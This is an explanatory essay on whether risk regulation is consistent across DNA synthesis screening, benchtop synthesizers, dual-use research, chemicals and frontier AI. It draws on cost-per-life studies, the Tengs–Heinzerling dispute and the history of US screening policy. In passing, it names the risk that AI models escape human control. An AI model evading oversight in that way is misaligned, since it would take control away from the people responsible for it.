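# Consistency of Risk Regulation across AI, Synthetic Biology and Chemicals

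## The consistency argument and the five regimes it compares

Risk regulation consists of the rules governments use to limit activities that could injure or kill people. Legislators and agencies mostly write these rules one activity at a time, often in response to a particular accident or scientific advance, so the rules differ considerably in scope and severity. The question of consistency is whether these differences match the size of the risks. It often comes up for five activities that could, at worst, cause very great harm: selling made-to-order DNA, selling machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, doing biological research that others could misuse, handling dangerous chemicals, and developing the most capable AI models. An activity's regime is the set of laws, funding conditions, treaties and voluntary commitments that govern it.

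Laboratories usually order DNA from companies that make it to their specifications. In November 2026 the White House told laboratories with federal life-sciences funding to buy such DNA only from certified suppliers, who must check both the order and the customer. The requirement takes full force in October 2027. Privately funded laboratories may still buy identical DNA from any supplier. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US security nonprofit, examines this gap.

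Gaps like this one give rise to an argument with a simple form:

1. Like risks deserve like treatment.
2. Regime A is stricter than regime B.
3. The risk that B governs is as large as the risk that A governs, or larger.

If all three hold, A and B are inconsistent, but people can conclude from the same premises either that regulators should loosen A or that they should tighten B. In the DNA case, the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to extend the checks to every supplier, whoever the buyer is. A federal grantee who finds the checks burdensome could point to the same gap and ask why only grantees should face them. Choosing between the two conclusions requires a further premise that the comparison does not supply, either that A protects people more than it should or that B protects them less than it should.

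Trade law already uses a version of this argument. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may set their own level of protection against diseases in food and animals, but they may not draw arbitrary distinctions between comparable risks. Canada challenged Australia's ban on imported salmon, and the WTO's Appellate Body found that the ban broke the rules, in part because Australia admitted other fish that posed comparable disease risks. On July 19, 1999, Australia replaced the ban with new import guidelines. Canada challenged those too and mostly lost. According to Taylor's legal analysis of the dispute, the panel found all but one provision soundly based and in line with the guidelines for fish outside the salmon family. In this case, inconsistency led Australia to loosen its rules. But the comparison was easy, because it was between kinds of fish under a single national regulator,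 and the WTO's consistency rules serve a narrow purpose. Trade lawyers treat inconsistent rules as a sign of hidden protectionism, whereas people who compare DNA rules with AI rules usually suspect misplaced priorities, which are harder to prove.

The norm also exists inside single statutes. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels* summarizes the European Union's AI Act as regulating higher risks more strictly, so that spam filters face few rules or none. This principle ranks AI applications against one another but not against chemicals or gene synthesis, and no legislature has adopted a ranking that covers all five activities.

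### What makes two risks alike

Much of the difficulty comes from the word "risk". The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, distinguishes four common senses of the word: an unwanted event that may or may not happen, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its statistical expectation value (the probability multiplied by the size of the harm). Lung cancer is a risk in the first sense and smoking in the second.

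Lawmakers have not settled on one meaning of "risk" either. The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), the law on chemical accidents known as Seveso III, defines it as only the likelihood of a specific effect within a given period or in given circumstances. The AI Act, whose definitions appear in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines it as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A warehouse where small leaks are common could therefore count as more or less risky than one where a disaster is barely possible, depending on which law's definition is used. Anyone who claims that B's risk is as large as A's has to say which quantity they mean.

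Seveso III defines hazard as the intrinsic property of a substance or situation that gives it the potential to do damage. A full tank of chlorine is the same hazard whether its walls are sound or corroded, but the risk is much greater if they are corroded. The two laboratories on the same street hold the same hazard because their DNA is identical, but their risks could differ because their staff, locks and supervision may differ. Legislators often tie rules to hazard, for example by listing substances, because a list is easier to write and enforce than a probability.

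Risks are usually compared by expected deaths, the probability of an event multiplied by the number of deaths it would cause. In Hansson's example, 200 deep-sea divers each run a 0.1% risk of dying in an operation, which gives 0.2 expected deaths. Expected deaths from different accidents can be added, so an operation with a 1% chance of an accident that kills five people and a 2% chance of one that kills one person has 0.01 × 5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.07 expected deaths. This lets an analyst put a chemical plant and a laboratory on the same scale, and claims that one risk is "as large as" another usually rely on that scale.

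On a scale of expected deaths, a 1 in 1,000 chance that 1,000 people die is equal to a 1 in 10 chance that ten people die, although people who favor precaution give more weight to the improbable disaster. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, explains that the best argument for minimizing expected deaths depends on averaging. If a region expects 300 road deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 without, then about 100 more people will actually die without them, because road accidents are numerous enough for chance to even out. But if the choice is between a 0.001 chance of an event that kills 50 people and a 0.1 chance of an event that kills one, the expected deaths are 0.05 and 0.1, and nobody can know beforehand that choosing the smaller figure will lead to fewer deaths. An engineered pandemic or a catastrophe caused by AI is much more like this second case than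 like road traffic.

Which risks count as alike also depends on how an agency groups them. Hansson notes that protecting workers from radiation may get one priority when officials group it with other radiation problems and another when they group it with other workplace problems. An agency could group a DNA synthesizer with mail-order DNA, where it would look under-regulated, or with laboratory equipment in general, where it would look heavily regulated.

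### Three meanings of "consistent"

Suppose everyone agrees on the size of the risks. "Like treatment" can still mean at least three things.

Consistency can mean equal residual risk, which is the risk that remains once people obey the rules. Regulators would then bring every activity down to the same level of risk, perhaps by capping any one person's chance of being killed. According to Hansson, the most commonly proposed caps are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, and it is difficult to find any proposal above 1 in 10,000.

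Consistency can mean equal marginal cost per death averted, which is the cost of preventing one more expected death by making a rule slightly stricter. Regulators would tighten some rules and relax others until this cost was the same everywhere. Economists favor this approach because it prevents the most deaths for a given sum. In the published talk *Seven Myths of Risk*, Hansson (2000) calls the idea of deciding all sectors by one such calculation a "technocratic dream". He gives the example of traffic safety, which he says belongs to town planning as much as to risk analysis.

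Consistency can also mean that regulators ask the same questions about every risk and accept that the answers will differ. This is closer to Hansson's own position. He argues that one has to give reasons why a particular person, his "Ms Smith", may be exposed to a risk, not just why the risk is acceptable in the abstract.

Two activities can be equally risky but differ in how much it costs to prevent a death. In a hypothetical country, ferries and quarries each expose 100,000 people to danger, and in an average year ten of those people die on the ferries and ten at the quarries. Preventing one more death costs $2 million on the ferries and $6 million at the quarries.

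An official who wants equal residual risk would leave the rules alone, since everyone exposed already faces the same yearly chance of death, 1 in 10,000. One who wants equal marginal cost would change them. Relaxing the quarry rules enough to cause one more death saves about $6 million, and spending that money on ferry safety prevents three. Yearly deaths fall from twenty to eighteen at no extra cost, and the official would keep shifting money until preventing one more death cost the same in both places.

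An official who insists on asking the same questions about both activities asks how many people die, what prevention costs, who gains, and whether the people in danger agreed to the risk. The ferry passengers chose to travel and benefit from the crossing, while the quarries kill villagers who breathe the dust and earn nothing from the stone. This official tightens the quarry rules, which costs $6 million or more for each death averted, and leaves the ferries alone. Officials working from the same facts therefore give the country three different recommendations: change nothing, loosen the quarry rules, or tighten them.

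The example avoids one difficulty with residual risk because the two activities expose equal numbers of people. When the numbers differ, a limit on each person's risk can also conflict with a limit on total deaths. Hansson imagines a gas leak at a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who would have a 0.9 risk of dying, or vent the gas, which would expose each of 10,000 neighbors to a 0.001 risk of death. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths, and venting means ten. Hansson thinks a rational person could still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair for one individual to bear nearly all the danger.

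### The five regimes

Gene synthesis screening means checking orders for made-to-order DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, before the material leaves the supplier. It is meant to keep people from obtaining the genetic material of dangerous pathogens and toxins by mail. Scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002, and by the mid-2000s private firms had developed screening software that gene synthesis companies could use voluntarily (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). The United States regime now combines voluntary company practice with a condition on federal research money.

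Benchtop synthesizers make DNA or RNA in the buyer's own laboratory. The harm to prevent is the same, but no supplier sees each order, so a rule has to apply to the sale of the machine or to the machine itself. In the United States, the rule is again a condition of federal funding, so buyers and makers outside federally funded science have no equivalent federal duty.

Rules on dual-use research cover work done for good ends whose results or products could also cause harm through accident or misuse. In July 2026 the White House issued a policy against "dangerous gain-of-function research", its term for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven listed ways and could have serious consequences for society. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, placed such work among the "categories of research too risky to pursue" in an opinion article quoted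 in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Because this is executive policy, a later president can revise it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), the only US biosafety and biosecurity rules with legal penalties in an overarching federal law are those of the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers only certain agents and toxins.

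Chemical controls address two separate harms, the use of chemical weapons and industrial accidents. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and gives international inspectors access to relevant parts of the chemical industry. Seveso III, a binding EU law, covers accidents at sites that hold dangerous substances above set quantities. Of the five regimes, only the chemical one relies heavily on a near-universal treaty with its own inspectors.

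Frontier AI rules cover the most capable general-purpose models. They address the risks that people will use a model to build weapons or attack computer systems, and that models will escape human control. The EU regulates these models through a statute, the AI Act, which has a special category of "systemic risk" for harms that the most capable models could spread widely through society. Congress has passed no broad AI law, as the Congressional Research Service notes, which leaves much of the field in the United States to the states and companies. OpenAI, for instance, published a framework in May 2026 that describes how it assesses and reduces risks from cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control.

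### Describing how strict a regime is

To say that one regime is stricter than another, we need some description of strictness, or oversight intensity. Seven features cover most of what matters. In the table, the DNA examples follow the Nuclear Threat Initiative's account of the November 2026 policy, and the chemical examples follow the European Union directive.

| Feature | Question | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
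| Legal force | Is the rule a treaty, a statute, a funding condition or a pledge? | Select Agent rules are law; the screening protocol of the gene synthesis industry is a pledge |
| Coverage | Whom does the rule bind, and whom does it leave out? | US DNA buyers with federal funding, but not those without |
| Trigger | What fact brings an activity under the rule? | The quantity of a dangerous substance on a site |
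| Prior checks | What must happen before the activity goes ahead? | A supplier screens the order before shipping DNA |
| Verification | Who confirms that people comply, and how? | Officials visit chemical sites and examine their records |
| Reporting duties | What must people tell the authorities? | Suppliers report suspicious DNA orders |
| Penalties | What does a breach cost? | Up to five years without access to federal funding |

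These features do not add up to a score. One regime is clearly stricter than another only if it is at least as demanding on every feature, which is rare. The new DNA policy has heavy penalties and requires independent testing of the screening tools, but it leaves out private buyers. Seveso III applies to any operator in the EU above the threshold quantities, regardless of who funds the site. Which of the two is stricter depends partly on whom one is worried about, because losing federal grants is a serious threat to a careless university laboratory but no threat to someone who has never applied for one.

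## The economic case for treating risks alike, and its critics

Economists favor equalizing the marginal cost per death averted across risks because this provably prevents the most deaths for a given budget.

To prove this, let x₁, x₂ and so on be the amounts the government spends on each risk, which together use up a fixed budget, and let fᵢ(xᵢ) be the number of deaths that spending xᵢ on risk i averts. The derivative fᵢ′(xᵢ) is the number of deaths that one more dollar would avert. If f₁′(x₁) is larger than f₂′(x₂), moving a dollar from risk 2 to risk 1 averts more deaths than it causes, so the original division was not the best. The government can keep improving the division until f₁′(x₁) = f₂′(x₂) = … = λ. The marginal cost per death averted is 1/λ, and it is the same for every risk that receives money. A risk gets nothing if even the first dollar spent on it would avert fewer than λ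 deaths.

The proof assumes diminishing returns, meaning that officials do the most effective things first. Suppose the government pays for road lighting, which averts a death for every $1 million, and filters on factory chimneys, which avert one for every $10 million. Officials move money from filters to lighting, $40 million at a time. Lighting becomes less effective as they run out of dangerous junctions to light, and each cut to filters does more harm once the least useful ones are gone.

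| Transfer | Cost per death averted, filters | Extra deaths without the filters | Cost per death averted, lighting | Deaths averted by the lighting | Net lives saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First $40 million | $10 million | 4 | $1 million | 40 | 36 |
| Second | $8 million | 5 | $2 million | 20 | 15 |
| Third | $5 million | 8 | $4 million | 10 | 2 |
| Fourth | $4 million | 10 | $5 million | 8 | −2 |

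The first three transfers save a net 53 lives. The fourth would lose a net two, so officials stop after the third, when averting another death costs roughly $4 million to $5 million in either program.

Real marginal costs can climb much faster than this. Graham and Vaupel (1981), in *Value of a Life*, list estimates for workplace limits on acrylonitrile, a chemical used to make plastics. Limiting exposure to 2 parts per million cost $3.5 million per life saved. Tightening the limit from 2 parts to 1 cost $28.8 million per life, and tightening it from 1 part to 0.2 cost $169.2 million. One step may therefore be justified and the next too strict, and an average over all the steps would hide the difference.

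### The evidence of waste

John Graham was a young staff member at the National Academy of Sciences when that article appeared, and James Vaupel was a professor at Duke University. In *Perspectives on Modern Regulatory Governance* (2017), a Duke oral history, Graham traces the work to Vaupel's concern that so many Americans died young, which is also why Vaupel preferred to count years of life instead of lives.

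Graham and Vaupel compared 57 policy options taken from 35 earlier studies. The median cost per life saved was $50,000 for options before the Consumer Product Safety Commission and $64,000 for highway safety. For the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) it was $2.6 million, and for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration it was $12.1 million. Critics of this kind of analysis often object that nobody knows what a life is worth in dollars. Graham and Vaupel found that the exact value seldom mattered, because only 11 of the 57 options cost between $170,000 and $3 million per life, the range over which two leading surveys of the subject disagreed. They also called their comparison crude and warned that the 35 studies might not be representative.

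Graham moved to Harvard, where he supervised a much larger survey led by the doctoral student Tammy Tengs. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected published estimates of the cost per year of life saved for 587 measures in the United States, from vaccination to airplane safety to limits on benzene. The median was $42,000 overall, $19,000 in medicine, $48,000 in injury reduction and $2.8 million in the control of toxic substances, nearly 150 times the medical figure.

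These medians do not show waste, since people might be using all the cheap measures and none of the expensive ones. To test for waste, Tengs and Graham (1996), in *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving*, took the 185 measures that had national data and asked experts what share of each measure's intended recipients had received it by 1992. They multiplied that share by the measure's full cost to estimate current spending. They then reassigned the money on paper, starting with the measure that cost the least per year of life saved and working up until the money ran out.

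In a 1997 report for the National Center for Policy Analysis (NCPA), a think tank, Tengs estimated that current spending of $21.4 billion a year saved about 592,000 years of life, and that the same money could have saved about 1.23 million. The 1996 study estimated that this would have meant 60,200 more lives saved each year. Alternatively, the country could have saved as many lives as before and spent $31.1 billion less a year. That is more than it was spending, which is possible because some measures save more money than they cost. Advising pregnant smokers to quit, for instance, saves more in medical bills than it costs in doctors' time.

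Tengs, for example, compares controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants, which cost $5.4 million per year of life saved, with screening black newborns for sickle cell disease, which costs $236 per year of life saved. Moving $45,000 a year from the first to the second would pay to screen the 20% of these infants who went unscreened and add 192 years of life.

The least cost-effective measure in the optimal plan cost about $600,000 per year of life saved. Tengs thought this was probably more than Americans were willing to pay, so the best policy might have been to spend less in total and still save more lives than before. The equal-marginal-cost rule determines how to divide a budget, but not how large the budget should be.

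### Heinzerling's reply

In 2001 President Bush nominated Graham to run the White House office that reviews federal regulations. Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified against him, and 37 senators voted no. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, Heinzerling (2002) reported what she found when she checked the 185 measures against their original sources.

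Ninety of the measures were environmental controls in the EPA's area, and the EPA had put 11 of these into effect. The other 79 had never operated, in most cases because the agency had rejected them or never proposed them. Thirty-one of the 90 were bans on particular asbestos products. The EPA never banned ten of those products, and a federal court overturned the other 21 bans in 1991. The most expensive measure in the 1995 survey was a control on chloroform from paper mills, at $99 billion per year of life saved. The EPA had not proposed it, although Graham had called it an EPA standard in print.

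This matters because the 60,200 figure comes from moving money out of expensive measures and into cheap ones, and if nobody was spending money on a measure, there was none to move. Tengs replied in a statement to the Senate that the 1996 study had assumed zero implementation for only 20 of the 185 measures. Heinzerling took this as confirmation. If 79 environmental measures never took effect and Tengs and Graham had assumed zero implementation for at most 20, they must have treated at least 59 as though someone were paying for them.

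Tengs explained that, according to the experts, firms might have carried out some of these controls without any rule. Heinzerling thought this implausible, because a firm has little reason to spend millions of dollars voluntarily for each year of life saved when the benefit goes to the public. The evidence favors her in at least one case. Tengs's 1997 report, published six years after the court's ruling, describes a ban on asbestos in brake blocks as "current practice".

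It is hard to say how much of the 60,200 survives, since Tengs and Graham did not publish their implementation figures, but Tengs's report allows a rough bound. It puts the cost of all the regulations counted as implemented at $4.11 billion a year, less than a fifth of the $21.4 billion. If the environmental measures are among those regulations, as seems likely, the imaginary money cannot exceed that amount. Removing it would also take away the least productive dollars in the optimal plan. So the broad claim that Americans could save many more lives with the money they already spend on safety and medicine probably holds in a reduced form.

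The claim about regulation, which anyone comparing regulatory regimes needs, rests on much weaker data. The same report repeats the exercise for 139 government regulations alone and finds that the $4.11 billion could have saved 211,000 years of life instead of 94,000. Heinzerling's 90 environmental measures would make up nearly two-thirds of that list, and 81 of the 90 came under legal provisions that Congress had since rewritten or that the EPA had stopped using for bans.

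Tengs answered that critics had misread the research, which was "simply not focussed on the EPA". Heinzerling partly agrees, since more than half of the potential gain lay in medicine, about 5% in the control of toxic substances, and less than 2% in moving money around within the EPA. But she objects that Graham promoted the misreading by telling Congress that the present allocation amounted to "statistical murder" and by citing the 60,000 figure when he argued for regulatory reform.

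She also found that the list counted some measures more than once. Controls on arsenic from glass plants appeared twice in the 1995 survey, at $2.3 million per year of life in one entry and $51 million in the other, so a planner could appear to save money just by choosing the lower estimate. The duplicates also give a sense of how uncertain such estimates are. Graham had the same problem in his own work. For his dissertation he asked eight experts how many lives air bags would save, and he told the Duke University interviewers that when he later checked the outcome, the true number was about a third of his central estimate. The experts had been roughly right about people who wore seat belts but badly wrong about people who did not. Errors of threefold or even twentyfold would not remove a 150-fold gap between medicine and toxin control, but they could easily reverse the ranking of two regulations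 with closer estimates.

Part of the gap also comes from what Tengs and Graham left out. They acknowledged that the measures had other benefits but counted only years of life, so a rule got no credit for preventing nonfatal illness or damage to wildlife. Analysts can often estimate the cancer deaths from a chemical but not the other deaths, which then count as zero.

They also discounted future years of life by 5% a year, so a year of life 42 years from now counts as about an eighth of a year today. This lowers the value of preventing cancers that take decades to appear. Heinzerling points out that at this rate the deaths of one billion people in 500 years count for less than one death now, which is a serious problem for using the method on rare catastrophes.

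Tengs defended discounting with an argument known as the Keeler-Cretin paradox. Suppose that $1 million saves one life today, and that money doubles in about 14 years at 5% interest. If lives saved later count as much as lives saved now, waiting 14 years saves two lives, waiting 28 years saves four, and the money should never be spent. Heinzerling replied that the cost of saving a life may rise as well, and that nobody can go back later and prevent an exposure that has already happened. Her reply works well for pollution but is less convincing for measures like screening, which a government can postpone.

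### Why regimes drift apart

Stephen Breyer, a federal appeals judge who soon joined the Supreme Court, gave the best-known explanation of inconsistent risk regulation in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). He described agencies that spend heavily to remove the last small part of a risk, take up risks in a more or less random order, and differ from one another in their methods and values. One of his examples is a toxic waste site in New Hampshire, where the parties litigated over $9.3 million of extra cleanup. The site was a swamp where no children played, and it was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of the soil on 70 days a year without significant harm. The extra cleanup would have raised this to 245 days.

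Breyer blamed a cycle in which the public becomes alarmed about a risk, Congress responds with strict and detailed instructions, and agencies facing scientific uncertainty fill the gaps with cautious assumptions. The results look arbitrary, public trust falls, and Congress writes even stricter instructions. He proposed a small group of experienced civil servants with authority across agencies, who could move effort from minor risks to major ones. During the Senate debate on Graham, Senator Fred Thompson cited Breyer's writings on risk as evidence that Graham's views were not extreme, according to the Congressional Record (2001).

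Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues gave a psychological account in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (2001), arguing that people judge a case by comparing it with others in the same category. Most people will agree that an eagle is large and a cabin is small, because they compare the eagle with other birds and the cabin with other buildings. These comparisons cause no confusion when the answer is an adjective, but they do when it is a sum of money.

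To test whether people judge different kinds of cases consistently, researchers recruited 1,035 jury-eligible people in Travis County, Texas. Each participant judged one lawsuit alone, then judged a second from a different category while comparing it with the first. One pair consisted of a case in which a child was injured because a safety cap failed and a case in which a company sold repainted cars as new. Some participants set punitive damages. For personal injury cases, the median award was $1 million when participants saw the case alone and $2.25 million when they compared it with a case of financial harm. Awards for financial harm did not change significantly. Participants were consistent within each category, but the judgments they made of cases seen alone were inconsistent with those they made when comparing cases across categories.

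Sunstein and Kahneman's team found the same pattern in government. Penalties set by a single agency tend to rise sensibly with the seriousness of the offense, but they make little sense next to another agency's penalties. An official who sets fines for unsafe workplaces thinks about other unsafe workplaces, and might face complaints about trespassing on another agency's territory if they considered harm to endangered species as well. The team attributes the large differences in spending per life saved partly to the same lack of comparison. That explanation is an extrapolation, because the participants were setting punishments and donations, not safety standards. But it fits the regimes for DNA, chemicals and AI, whose rules come from separate bodies with little reason to look at each other's work.

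The proposed remedy is a "coherence commission" that would check judgments across categories, much like Breyer's group of civil servants. Sunstein and his coauthors are cautious about it. They doubt that people hold a single consistent set of moral views for it to discover, and they say a coherent system can still be bad. In their experiment, comparing harms mostly raised the award for the worse harm and left the award for the lesser harm unchanged. This result offers little support for the idea that comparison will show stricter treatment to be excessive.

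### Consent, distribution and democracy

Hansson would object even to a coherence commission that worked perfectly. He rejects the idea that measures as different as mammography and workplace safety should meet one standard, and his reasons go beyond the links between traffic safety and town planning. (He also rejects, as a fallacy, the inference that a risk is acceptable because it is smaller than one people already accept.)

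One reason is that adding up deaths ignores who bears the risk. Hansson imagines a polluting factory in Sweden whose economic benefits to the country outweigh the total harm to health. The neighbors carry all the health risk but receive only a small share of the benefits. He notes that mainstream economics usually refuses to call a change an improvement if it makes someone worse off without their agreement, yet risk analysts routinely accept such changes. He would give every person a right not to be put at risk by others. Apart from exceptional cases, society could override that right only when doing so is in the person's own interest.

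His other reason is political. Analysts include the factors they can count, such as deaths and money, and leave out those they cannot, such as social isolation or the decline of a local culture. Elected bodies can consider all of these and bargain over them. Experts also make mistakes, and Hansson argues that for an outsider the chance that the experts are wrong may be a large part of the risk. Senator Joe Lieberman made a related point in the *Nomination Hearing of Dr. John Graham* (2001), saying that health and safety laws are attempts by legislators to express values and to draw the line between what is acceptable and what is not.

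A defender of the economic rule can accept much of this. Graham and Vaupel wrote that policymakers may have legitimate reasons to spend more on preventing some deaths than others, such as when a disease is especially painful or the victims did not choose the exposure, but they asked how much more. If voters decided that a death from involuntary exposure should count five times as much as any other, the median toxin control would cost the equivalent of $560,000 per year of life, still almost thirty times the medical median. Legislators who want a difference that large can vote for it, but they can do so deliberately only if they have seen the numbers.

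Defenders of the economic case can also point out that unscreened newborns did not consent to their risk either. A policy that protects the neighbors of a phosphorus plant at $5.4 million per year of life saved, while infants go without a $236 test, also has victims, who are harder to see because no company caused their disease.

Hansson's view can answer this, but only in some cases. The plant imposes a risk on its neighbors to make money, whereas nobody imposes sickle cell disease on a child. Many people think it worse to cause a harm than to fail to prevent one, and voters cannot simply trade away, at five to one, a right not to be put at risk. Where a government is choosing between two ways to protect people from natural disease, this objection has little force and the economic rule looks very strong. Where a government would let one party endanger another, the saving to the first party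 does little to justify the risk.

### When private firms pay

The phosphorus example has a more practical flaw. The $45,000 that Tengs would move to newborn screening belongs to the plant's owners, who spend it on emission controls. If the EPA relaxed the rule, they would keep the money. Tengs counted costs the same way whoever paid them, which is standard practice in economics, but the proof at the start of this section applies to a budget that someone can divide.

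It fits a charitable donor well. Our World in Data's *Many of us can save a child's life* advises donors on this basis, with an example in which $1 million saves two lives through a good charity and 200 through the best one. It also suits a finance ministry or an aid agency, the kind of reader *Save 4.2 Million Lives* (2023) addresses when it recommends 12 "best buy" policies for poorer countries. It does not describe rules that require different companies to spend their own money.

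Economists have a second argument that does not need a shared budget. Suppose society is willing to pay V to avert one expected death. If each regulator tightens its own rule until averting one more death would cost V, the marginal cost is the same everywhere, even though no money has passed between firms. Tengs cites estimates that Americans trade money against the risk of death at $3 million to $7 million per life. If V is $5 million, regulators should drop a chimney filter that averts a death for $10 million and expand road lighting that averts one for $1 million.

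This argument reaches the same rule, but it gives a weaker reason for loosening any regulation. Under a shared budget, the $10 million saved by removing the filter would save ten lives elsewhere. Under the second argument, one neighbor dies, the factory's owners and customers gain $10 million, and the result counts as a net benefit of $5 million. A government could spend that gain on road lighting, but only if it passed a tax to collect it. Heinzerling similarly criticizes the 1996 study for comparing life-saving measures only with one another, although the money might otherwise go to soft drinks, cable television or farm subsidies, and cutting those would cause fewer deaths.

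Most of the money at stake in the five regimes is private. A gene synthesis company pays its own screening staff, a chemical company maintains its own tanks, and an AI developer pays to test its own models. If a government dropped one of these duties, the money saved would not go to the other two. The economic rule applies more directly to the public part of each regime, such as inspectors' salaries and research grants. An agency with 50 inspectors has to divide their time between chemical plants and laboratories, so more time on one means less for the other.

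## Screening of DNA orders and benchtop synthesizers

Some suppliers of synthetic DNA screened their orders voluntarily for about two decades before the US government set any conditions on buying it. The current US rule applies to only some buyers. Suppliers pay for most of the checking. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards, does much of the government's work on screening and will test the screening tools.

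### How a supplier handles an order

Suppose a university laboratory orders a gene that is 900 nucleotides (letters of the genetic code) long. Under the policy that the White House issued on November 5, 2026, the supplier first confirms that the buyer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate reason to want the material. The industry calls this check "know your customer", a term also used in banking.

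The supplier then sends the sequence to a screener, a tool or service that compares it with a list of "sequences of concern" (stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins). NIST maintains the list and the algorithm that determines what belongs on it. If the screener finds no match and the customer passes vetting, the supplier makes and ships the gene.

A person reviews each match, because harmless organisms share genes with dangerous ones and similarity alone is a poor test. In 2004, for example, the US Congress made it a crime to synthesize the smallpox virus without authorization, punishable by 25 years to life in prison, and defined the virus to include anything with more than 85% of its gene sequence. As Epstein and colleagues recount, DNA companies worried that this definition arguably covered vaccinia, the virus in the smallpox vaccine. A reviewer who knows that the customer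 develops vaccines can clear an order that a similarity threshold would stop.

If the reviewer cannot clear the order, the supplier refuses it and reports it. Under the new policy, screeners report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers report any concerns they could not resolve. The supplier keeps its screening records and its exchanges with the customer for at least eight years, so investigators can return to an order that looked innocent at the time.

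Stricter review makes a supplier less likely to ship something dangerous but more likely to delay legitimate science. The funder Sentinel Bio wants to limit both errors. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) sets out its goals for 2030, which include cheap and easy access for legitimate customers and having 90% of providers correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic trials.

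### From voluntary practice to a funding condition

Blue Heron Biotech, founded in 1999, was one of the first companies to screen DNA orders. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it tried a program called Blackwatch, which compared orders with the genomes of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that US law controls most tightly. Blackwatch used its own database, so Blue Heron never had to send a customer's sequence elsewhere. This mattered commercially because an order can reveal what a customer is developing.

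In 2004 the Harvard geneticist George Church proposed that suppliers screen every order, that the government license synthesis machines and their chemical supplies, and that a central clearinghouse investigate matches. Two years later *The Guardian* reported that it had bought a short fragment of the smallpox genome by mail. That summer Blue Heron and six other companies formed a consortium, partly to harmonize their screening and partly to lobby for well-defined regulation before anything bad happened. The consortium worked out a reporting protocol with the FBI, but the group relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive. In November 2009 five firms founded a more durable successor, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members follow a common protocol for checking both sequences and customers.

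In December 2006, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended common screening standards and proposed the idea behind today's policy, tying federal funding to the use of compliant vendors. The officials who took up the report in 2007 preferred voluntary guidelines, which were easier to update than legislation and required no new regulatory machinery. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published these guidelines in 2010.

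HHS revised its 2010 screening guidelines in 2023. The 2010 version applied to double-stranded DNA, but by 2023 laboratories could easily convert RNA into DNA and back, so HHS decided to treat all synthetic genetic material with equal care, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2023). The spread of benchtop synthesizers was another reason for the revision. The new guidelines, which remained advisory, ask suppliers to verify every recipient of a sequence of concern and ask everyone involved to record transfers, according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a summary by ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness.

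The White House released the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on April 29, 2024, following an executive order on AI that President Biden had signed the previous October. As a condition of federal life-sciences funding, institutions were to buy only from suppliers that met the framework's screening standards. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes two planned stages. From April 26, 2025, suppliers would check sequences of 200 nucleotides or more against federal lists of controlled agents. From October 13, 2026, the threshold would fall to 50 nucleotides, and suppliers would also check for sequences known to contribute to toxicity or disease, even if they did not come from a listed agent.

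President Trump rescinded Biden's AI order in January 2025, which left the framework's standing in doubt. On May 5, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The replacement arrived 15 months after that deadline. In the meantime, ASPR stated only, in a notice on its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, that a new framework would come. The planned date for the 50-nucleotide threshold passed three weeks before the new policy appeared, and the policy will not take full effect for about another year.

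Federal screening policy in these years was less strict than the amount of official activity suggests. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) lists three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018 and 18 between 2022 and early 2026. Of those 18, nine are reports, strategies, letters or announcements, five are bills, and three are executive orders. Only the 2024 framework set out conditions for buying DNA, and the government withdrew its support for the framework before the second stage began.

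### The November 2026 policy

The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), requires recipients and subrecipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from "Adherent Suppliers". HHS will publish the list of these suppliers in coordination with the Department of Agriculture, according to the CITI Program's guide for research institutions, *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

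A company qualifies by sending orders of 50 nucleotides or more to a NIST-verified screener, verifying its customers, reporting flagged orders and keeping records for eight years. Companies may meet these duties jointly, so a small manufacturer can hire an outside service to do the screening. The White House is phasing the policy in over 340 days, with the final deadline in the second week of October 2027.

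Verification is the largest change from 2024. Under the old framework, a supplier could qualify by declaring that it complied, for example in a statement on its website. NIST will now set standards for screeners, test them, and "red-team" both screeners and suppliers by playing the part of an adversary. An academic and industry group had requested something similar. In June 2025, *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (Mackelprang, 2025) urged the government to require grantees, starting in January 2026, to buy only from suppliers that had passed an outside assessment of their sequence screening.

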